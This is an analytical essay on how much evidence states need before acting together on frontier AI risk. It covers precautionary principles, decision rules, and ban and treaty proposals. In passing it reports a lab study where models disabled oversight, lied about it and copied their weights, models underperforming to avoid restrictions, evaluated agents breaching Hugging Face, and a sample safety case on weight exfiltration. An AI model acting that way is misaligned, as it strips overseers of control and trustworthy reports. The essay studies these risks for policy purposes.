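# The burden of proof for international action on advanced AI before harms are demonstrated

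## What has to be shown, by whom, before states act together

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They write software, answer expert questions in science and work unsupervised for increasingly long periods. Some researchers warn that future models could cause harm on a larger scale than any AI system has so far. For instance, a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or people could lose control of a system that acts on its own, meaning they could no longer reliably steer, restrain or shut it down. Governments have to decide whether to act before such harm occurs. They disagree about how much evidence they need, who should supply it and what it would entitle them to do.

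Precautions in one country do little if other countries do not take them too. A state can forbid a dangerous training run on its own territory, but a company elsewhere can carry out the same run, and the resulting model may still reach that state's citizens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that a country has less reason to accept safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries will not adopt comparable ones, and that firms can move to wherever the rules are loosest. Governments acknowledged in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

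Joint action also has drawbacks, including, according to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of national sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations among countries that want different things. Some countries' participation also matters more than others'. According to the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent. An agreement that excluded both countries would not cover most of that computing power.

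### Burden, standard and default

Suppose a woman sues her neighbour for the price of a bicycle she believes he stole. She bears the *burden of proof*, which means that she must make the case and he need not prove anything. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses. The *standard of proof* is how strong her evidence must be to meet that burden. In an English or American civil court, it is usually "more likely than not". If prosecutors charge the neighbour with theft, they bear the burden and must meet a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. If both courts put the chance that he stole the bicycle at 75 per cent, he should have to pay for it but be acquitted of theft.

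Arguments about AI often confuse what the evidence shows with who has to provide it. A minister who says "nobody has proved these systems dangerous" may be right about the evidence and still have assumed, without argument, that the critics had to prove the danger.

A claim that a model is dangerous can be unproven without being false, because the search for evidence could have missed something. How much a clean test result should reassure states depends on how likely the test was to find the danger. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test never gives false alarms and detects the ability, if present, nine times in ten. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If the test would detect the ability only three times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7 per cent, which is little reassurance.

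Nobody knows which of those tests the real ones resemble. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Likewise, a developer's failure to prove a model safe does not show that it is dangerous.

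When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the default. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so AI development continues until enough governments agree to limit it, and in practice the burden of proof falls on whoever wants limits. Most countries take the opposite approach to medicines, keeping a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is acceptably safe, even if nobody has shown that it harms anyone. Proposals to apply the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action despite scientific uncertainty about a serious harm, are largely proposals to change the international default. That may be difficult. Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

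According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A state that must prove danger therefore depends on evidence held by firms with commercial reasons to keep it private. A developer that must prove safety is not much better placed. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Neither side could currently meet a very high standard of proof, so if one were required, choosing who bears the burden would come close to choosing the outcome.

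### Four grades of evidence

Strictly, *demonstrated harm* is harm that has occurred and that investigators have traced to its cause. In debates about AI, people use "demonstrated" for much less, and much of the disagreement comes from conflating four grades of evidence. Evidence for loss of control exists at three of these grades.

Theoretical argument is the lowest grade of evidence. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern that machines could escape human control decades before any machine was capable of it. One modern version of the argument holds that a system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions may resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue those goals once switched off.

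In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. A model in the same study copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers. Bengio told Transformer, in its interview *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and were now supported by empirical evidence. But his report, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, found that AI systems did not consistently show such abilities in deployment, and that in the laboratory they typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

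The third grade is a real incident without severe harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's September brief on the breach, summarised in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as a sign that control will last.

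The highest grade of evidence is severe harm itself, and there is none yet from loss of control. Other risks have already caused harm. Criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes are linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The evidence therefore has to be graded separately for each risk, because proof of one danger does not prove another.

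A higher grade is not always stronger evidence, because the four grades rank how close an observation comes to the feared outcome, not how well it is understood. A controlled experiment that several teams have repeated can support a firmer conclusion than a single unclear incident with half its logs missing. But the experiment leaves open whether the behaviour would appear in a more capable system outside the laboratory, with someone trying to stop it.

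Some companies have already acted on the second grade. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did not wait for evidence that a model had already helped one. In effect, they put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, found that the claim fell short, and added safeguards that let them release the models anyway. If their only option had been to scrap the models, they might well have asked for more evidence of danger first.

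### From incident reports to prohibition

States have a similar range of options, from measures that mostly gather information to measures that stop development altogether.

| Measure | What states would agree to do | Main cost if the danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reporting | Collect reports of accidents and near misses and pass them to one another | Paperwork, and some exposure of company secrets |
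| Common testing | Examine frontier models by the same methods | Slower releases, and the expense of skilled testers |
| Capability thresholds | Fix in advance the level of ability that triggers stricter measures | Little until a model crosses the line |
| Licensing | Require a permit before a company trains or releases certain models | Delay, and an advantage for firms that can afford the process |
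| Moratorium | Halt a kind of development for a set period | Benefits that arrive late |
| Prohibition | Ban a kind of development with no end date | Benefits that never arrive |

The order is rough, since a licence that no applicant can obtain amounts to a prohibition. Current proposals cover most of the range. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Two days after that report, three civil society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, made a proposal nearer the strict end. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable versions of themselves.

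Governments do not have to demand the same proof for every measure. Criminal law in the United States sets a higher standard where a mistake would do more harm. A police officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to make an arrest, and a court can convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

States can make two kinds of mistake: acting against a danger that was not real (a *false alarm*) and failing to act against one that was (a *missed alarm*). A lower standard of proof produces fewer missed alarms but more false ones, and a higher standard does the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both at once. Both kinds of mistake can do harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories have made the discovery of materials more than ten times faster, and an unnecessary moratorium could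 postpone gains like this. The panel also warns that the gap between AI capabilities and the methods for managing their risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The harm from a false alarm depends on the action taken. An unnecessary incident-reporting requirement wastes some officials' time, but an unnecessary prohibition could deprive people of large benefits. They might never find out that it was unnecessary, because when no disaster follows a ban, it is hard to tell whether the ban prevented one.

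The main reason to vary the standard is that some measures require greater sacrifices than others, but reversibility also matters. States can easily repeal a reporting duty that proves useless, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. Stricter measures also depend more on verification, or checking that other parties to an agreement comply, because a state that honours a moratorium while a rival cheats loses something it would not lose by filing honest incident reports.

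Choosing a mild measure can still be risky. If a danger is both real and close, a government that adopts incident reporting and stops there has done too little. A sceptic can also object that a weak standard of proof for the first step becomes a weak standard for the next, as agencies form around the rules and press for more. This objection has force where nobody has said in advance what further evidence the next step would need.

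### The evidence dilemma

Two international scientific bodies have described the underlying problem, and both call it the *evidence dilemma*. One of them produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, of February 2026. Its advisory panel included nominees of 29 countries, not including the United States, and of the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

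The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members, who include Americans and Chinese, serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, and its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so its work excludes some of the uses that worry defence ministries most.

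Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma that arises because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasizes the risk of waiting. It writes that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Elsewhere it says that deciding now means deciding with insufficient scientific grounding, but it does not explain what damage a bad early rule could do. Someone who read only the panel's account would be more inclined to favor acting early.

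The agreement between the two bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is one diagnosis that a wider group has endorsed. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* as its source for the dilemma, Bengio leads one body and helps to lead the other, and at least two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel.

The diagnosis is still plausible because the lag has identifiable causes. Major laws typically take years to negotiate, while the best systems improve from month to month. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held through three years of treaty talks, the length would grow about 35-fold to 500-fold, and the treaty would cover systems very different from those the delegates first studied. Tests also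 become less useful as models reach near-perfect scores, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It proposes better tests, methods for examining the inner workings of models, and continued tracking of systems after release, including through incident reports. All of these require money and access that independent evaluators mostly lack, so some of the evidence will become available only if governments act to obtain it.

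The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, and the panel describes itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel comes closest to giving advice when it says that rapid, coordinated international action on shared standards could reduce risks by avoiding a race to the bottom between companies and countries, but it does not say which standards, or how much proof should precede them. Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is, but states have to judge how likely it must be before they restrict a technology, and that judgement depends on which mistakes they would rather make.

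In the United Nations (2026) press release launching the *Preliminary Report*, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged leaders to act "together, and without delay". UN News, in *‘The science is here’*, quotes his message to governments as "do not wait". These are his words, not the panel's, and he assumes that the evidence already meets the standard for action, a judgement the panel left to governments.

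## The case for acting on a credible risk of severe harm

People who want states to act now mostly accept that the danger is unproven, but they argue that a credible risk of severe harm is reason enough, because proof may come only with the harm itself. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time it came, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists such failures among the main motives for the precautionary principle.

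The name "precautionary principle" covers many different rules. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed comparing them by splitting each into three parts: a *damage condition* (how bad the feared harm must be), a *knowledge condition* (how good the evidence for it must be) and a *remedy* (what to do when both conditions hold).

Three texts show how much the parts can vary. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a UN environmental conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998, and in 2000 the European Commission published a communication on its own approach.

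| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | No rule |
| Wingspread statement | Harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect remain partly unknown | Take precautions, after looking at all the alternatives | Whoever proposes the activity |
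| Commission communication | Effects too dangerous for the EU's chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Take proportionate measures and review them as the science develops | Depends on the case |

Under Rio Principle 15, a government cannot cite scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but it can object that a measure costs too much. Whoever wants the measure still has to make the case, though to a lower standard of proof. Only the Wingspread statement shifts the burden of proof itself as a general rule. The Commission took a middle course by letting regulators shift it case by case. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already had to show their products were safe before selling them in the EU, and regulators could place the same burden on other producers. The Commission also wanted measures to be proportionate.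 *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the view that judging proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis".

A developer who bears the burden of proof has to show that a model is safe to an agreed standard, not that it is absolutely safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the belief that absolute safety must be proved as a common misconception. It also points out that the burden affects what people find out. A company has a reason to run tests if it must show that a product is safe before releasing it, but may prefer not to look if it can sell the product until someone proves harm. Since AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models, this is a good argument for giving them at least part of the burden. As a compromise, regulators could supply some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers could supply information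 about the system.

A severe loss of control would meet all three damage conditions, although the Rio text concerns the environment and extends to AI only by analogy. Laboratory evidence of models deceiving their overseers probably meets the three knowledge conditions too. But those conditions are easy to meet, and the three texts don't specify whether a government should respond with incident reports or a ban.

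### Rules for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. Suppose someone must choose between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If she has no idea how likely each outcome is, B looks wiser. In choosing it she follows the *maximin* rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would be absurdly timid, so Gardiner reserves it for cases that satisfy four conditions:

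- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they would gain by taking the risk.
- The riskier options could end in unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A permanent loss of control would clearly be unacceptable. The other three conditions are harder to judge.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) recommends maximin for AI, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, because the risks are so hard to quantify. He also writes that a majority of AI experts in a survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, though in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Tokson concedes that the 10 per cent figure is a best guess but thinks it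 an informed one. Forecasters can estimate three chances separately and multiply them: that someone builds AI with superhuman general abilities, that it pursues goals people did not intend, and that humans then fail to survive. Each step has partial precedents, such as a system that was supposed to sort data quickly and instead deleted it.

These two arguments are hard to use together. If officials trust the 10 per cent estimate, they do not need maximin, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already favour a great deal of precaution. Those who distrust the estimate can use maximin but must find other grounds for thinking the threat realistic. Gardiner's condition about probabilities is therefore only partly met, because experts have estimates but nobody knows how good they are.

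According to Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". Researchers have seen parts of the loss-of-control scenario in the laboratory, but not a system keeping control against determined opposition. Whether the threat is realistic depends on whether those parts will combine as models improve, and experts disagree about that.

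The stricter remedies do not meet the condition about gains. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article about cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses Gardiner's rule and objects that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". That is a serious objection to a ban, but it barely applies to incident reporting, which would sacrifice few of those gains.

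Maximin can also rule out a remedy because it might not work, a weakness that matters a great deal for treaties. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The lake's death would mean a loss of 12 units of value, and the iron would mean a loss of 5 by harming animals that drink the water. If the treatment fails, the total loss is 17, compared with 12 for doing nothing, so a follower of maximin leaves the lake alone. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, favours treatment because it compares each choice with the best one that could have been made. The most regret possible after treating the lake is 5 units, if the iron fails, while after doing nothing it is 7, if the iron would have worked.

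An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If a major power stayed outside it or cheated, the world might bear the treaty's burdens and still suffer the catastrophe. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reads Gardiner's rule as requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. No current proposal for AI meets that requirement. Steel also objects that when all of Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is so easy that most other rules would lead to the same choice.

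Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued for special precautions against possible catastrophes. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, he recommended that regulators buy an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. States could, for instance, develop the means to detect and halt a large training run without deciding yet whether to use them. Loss of control meets the conditions for buying such an option better than it meets Gardiner's conditions, since the harm could be permanent and its likelihood is unknown. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that Sunstein's related Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

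In his later article, Sunstein is warier of maximin. He notes that earlier writers applied it to genetically modified crops and nuclear energy, examples that now "look badly out of date". He also describes a way to decide without probabilities. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even at the low end of that range. This does not settle the question for loss of control, because measures that address only that danger have no benefit if the danger is not real, so the low end of the range is zero.

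In the most uncompromising version of this case, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about risk and probability, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss would be impossible to recover from. A gambler who repeatedly stakes everything he owns will eventually go bankrupt, however good the odds on each bet, and will have nothing left to win the money back with. If an activity carries a chance *p* of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after *n* independent repetitions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent each time, the chance is 63 per cent after 100 repetitions and 95 per cent after 300.

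Taleb and his co-authors would apply the precautionary principle only to systemic harms, which can spread through the whole world, and leave local ones to ordinary risk management. LSE's *Risky Business* welcomes this limit because older versions of the principle can seem to apply to everything. Loss of control would be systemic if the system could copy itself across borders and resist removal. Developers also take the risk repeatedly, since they keep training new models, but the chance of ruin may not stay constant. If it started at 1 per cent and halved with each generation of models, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. If greater capability made each generation more dangerous, the total would climb faster than it would at a constant chance. The argument also sets no limit on how much to sacrifice to avoid a very small chance of ruin, which is a problem for any rule that gives such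 chances special weight.

### The argument from irreversibility and delay

Advocates of early action on AI do not need to settle which of these rules is best. Their main argument is about timing:

1. **Severity.** Losing control of a highly capable AI system could kill or permanently disempower much of humanity.
2. **Irreversibility.** People could not undo such an outcome, so they could not learn from the first disaster how to prevent a second.
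3. **Credibility.** This is a realistic possibility, and nobody can currently rule it out.
4. **Speed.** AI systems could progress from too weak to cause this outcome to strong enough within a few years.
5. **Treaty delay.** States need years to negotiate an effective agreement and put it into force.
6. So if states wait for demonstrated harm before they start, an agreement will probably come too late.
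7. Some useful steps towards an agreement cost little compared with the harm at stake.
8. So states should take those steps now.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) contains the first three premises and argues that the precautionary principle "must be applied" where severity is extreme and likelihood unknown. It describes several ways people could lose control of AI. Developers may give a system the wrong goal, or the system may be given the right goal but learn a different one. It may also seize the mechanism that rewards it and give itself high rewards. The paper adds that nobody has proved such scenarios impossible. That point carries little weight, since nobody can prove most fantasies impossible either. The risk's credibility rests on the specific mechanisms and on the experiments in which models have shown related behaviour.

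Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that commentators on AI, including well-qualified ones, often forget a rule familiar from aviation safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Under this rule, a sceptic who thinks catastrophe unlikely has not answered the case for action unless he thinks it unlikely enough to ignore safely, given its severity.

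Guterres reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, he urged governments on 1 July 2026 not to wait, arguing that they and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing without common rules. This argument would hold even without loss of control, for example if AI remained perfectly obedient to a few companies. But it cannot justify the strictest measures by itself, because losing influence over a technology is much less serious than permanently losing control of it.

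Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Bengio, said its members had agreed on every finding, so their report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". UN News quotes Bengio as saying there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement supports the third premise, but it is an argument for restrictions only if developers bear the burden of proof.

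There is good evidence that AI capabilities are improving quickly. Ressa noted that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. However, exam scores do not measure the ability to escape human control, so they do not show how close that danger is.

How long a treaty takes depends on its content. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes intrusive inspections, took about 12 years to negotiate, then more than four years to enter into force. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and it took effect in October. The delay premise is therefore strong for verified limits on AI development and weak for simple reporting duties. The argument also relies heavily on irreversibility, because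 governments can act quickly after a disaster, as they did after Chernobyl, if it leaves them able to act. If smaller AI failures reliably came before large ones, states could wait for more evidence than the argument assumes.

The conclusion is also weaker than some of its supporters suggest. It gives states a reason to start early on the slow parts of an agreement, especially verification methods, but it does not show that they should prohibit anything yet.

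### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. States may lose control of AI if they allow development to continue, but stopping it may delay medical treatments or hand the lead to a government that breaks an agreement to stop. A rule against taking any credible risk of serious harm would forbid both courses.

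Critics also argue that the weak form of the precautionary principle, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty. The AI debate suggests otherwise, since Tokson was replying to commentators who, by his account, wanted policymakers to disregard catastrophic AI risks because they are so uncertain.

The charge of paralysis is harder to answer, and Steel rejects several popular replies. One is to ignore any risk that falls below a minimum standard of evidence, but this fails whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet that standard. Another is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution, but then a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection would unreasonably disregard the spread of resistant bacteria. A third is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it.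 But a government that regulates is also acting, so this reply would count against regulation.

Steel proposes two tests to keep precautions proportionate. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also count against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. He suggests, for instance, that if no version could consistently recommend the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, nobody could use the principle to justify that war.

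A precautionary rule fails the consistency test if it prohibits the remedy it recommends. The rule "if an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" fails because a ban on training frontier models could itself possibly cause one, for example if nuclear powers went to war over enforcing it. Steel favours a rule with a stricter knowledge condition: an activity should be phased out or significantly restricted if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. Incident reporting easily passes under this rule, since nobody has described a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. Mandatory testing probably passes too, although tests carry some danger, since the AI agents that breached Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time. Whether a moratorium passes depends on whether the secret development of AI by a less careful state is a plausible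 route to catastrophe or only a conceivable one.

Steel's reply defeats the charge of incoherence, because under his tests precaution rules out some measures and permits others. The tests also hold both sides to the same standard, so someone who accepts a detailed but unproven account of how an AI system might escape control cannot dismiss an equally detailed account of how a ban might backfire, and vice versa. However, the tests do not establish which account is correct. If both are plausible, a ban fails the consistency test, and states must look for a milder measure or a better-justified version of the principle.

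Efficiency alone might favor a reporting duty that does almost nothing to prevent loss of control, because that could be the cheapest consistent measure. Steel avoids this by having decision-makers choose a safety target first and then compare the costs of measures that would reach it. They still have to decide how much safety to demand. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* presents problems for strong versions of the principle such as Gardiner's and Steel's, chiefly that they are hard to reconcile with any trade between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. Most people accept some such trades, for example when they support research on dangerous viruses to develop vaccines. In a review of Steel's book, the philosopher Christian Munthe finds that it lacks ethical foundations. Two governments could accept Steel's logic and the same evidence about AI and still disagree about a treaty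 because one of them would give up more to avoid a catastrophe.

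## The case for prohibition until safety has been shown

Precautionary rules let states act without proof of danger. Advocates of prohibition go further. They want to ban everyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until someone who wants to build it shows that it is safe.

The best-known version of this demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and keep it under control. Public distrust could therefore keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied. The ban covers development as well as release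 because a system could escape from its developer's data centre without being released.

### Who supports a ban

The Statement has gathered well over 70,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Political opponents have also signed, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. These figures are relevant to the condition about public buy-in, but they are weak evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous, or of how voters would feel about a ban once it required them to give something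 up.

The institute has since called for licensing too. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to make AI companies guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, both before development and before release. Companies that could not comply would lose access to those countries' markets. His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Under a licensing system, regulators judge one model at a time, so in principle safe projects can go ahead, but Aguirre's system would amount to a ban for as long as no developer could give the guarantee.

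ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, has focused on legislators. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that it has briefed more than 400 of them in four countries and has the support of over 125 British lawmakers. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians had publicly backed the campaign by late November. Each group is roughly a tenth of its parliament. Not all of these British and Canadian supporters want a ban. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes them as calling for binding limits, "up to a ban".

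ControlAI also wrote a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, but Figueiredo wrote that it was exploring narrower national security measures (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

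In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban the same month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place, and would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban. It sets no condition for ending the ban on superintelligence. The day before the proposal, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). His opposition matters more than the number of signatures supporting a ban, because a treaty without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI computing power.

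### A halt led by the United States and China

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty for an international ban, with commentary. The paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since societies go to great lengths to prevent nuclear accidents hundreds of times less likely.

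The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would propose limits and coordinate inspections. The main limits concern the amount of computation that developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps:

| Training run | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
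| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities open to inspection. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone trying to break the limits in secret would therefore need either a long time or a cluster big enough for inspectors to find.

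Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, after five years developers could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too little to require approval. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea is harder to detect than a data centre, which needs a power supply and thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so monitoring them is conceivable, though unusually intrusive.

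The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it, including a years-long record of solving problems in *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project might then cautiously continue development. The Executive Council could change the limits only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place. Either could also block the Council from permanently tightening the limits, even if new algorithms had made the old ones useless.

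One reason not to wait for clearer signs of danger to halt development is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so developers could build a dangerous one by accident. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control its use, which is harder than controlling a few large training runs. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, adds that monitoring is feasible today because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and because satellites can spot large data centres. He warns that within a few years, developing superintelligence may take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

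This is a good argument for building the monitoring system early. It less clearly supports a ban lasting decades, because cheaper methods would also make the ban harder to enforce. Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is not very reassuring either. He points out that nobody has used one in war since 1945, but a ban on superintelligence has to prevent anyone from building it. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's researchers think even one superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Evasion and racing by countries outside the agreement would therefore be a greater problem than they have been for nuclear weapons.

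### What a developer would have to show

In other dangerous industries, companies often present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A simple one for an AI model might look like this:

- **Claim:** Over the next year, this model will not copy itself out of the developer's network.
- **Argument:** To get out, the model would have to obtain its own weights, send them past the network's limits on outgoing data and avoid alerting the staff. It cannot do all three, even if it tries.
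- **Evidence:** Testers told the model to try and it failed. Engineers measured the data limits, and staff caught nearly all of the escapes that testers staged.

A reviewer can challenge each part separately. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, or the model might be able to persuade an employee to carry the weights out. The claim may also be too narrow, since a model could do a lot of damage without leaving the network.

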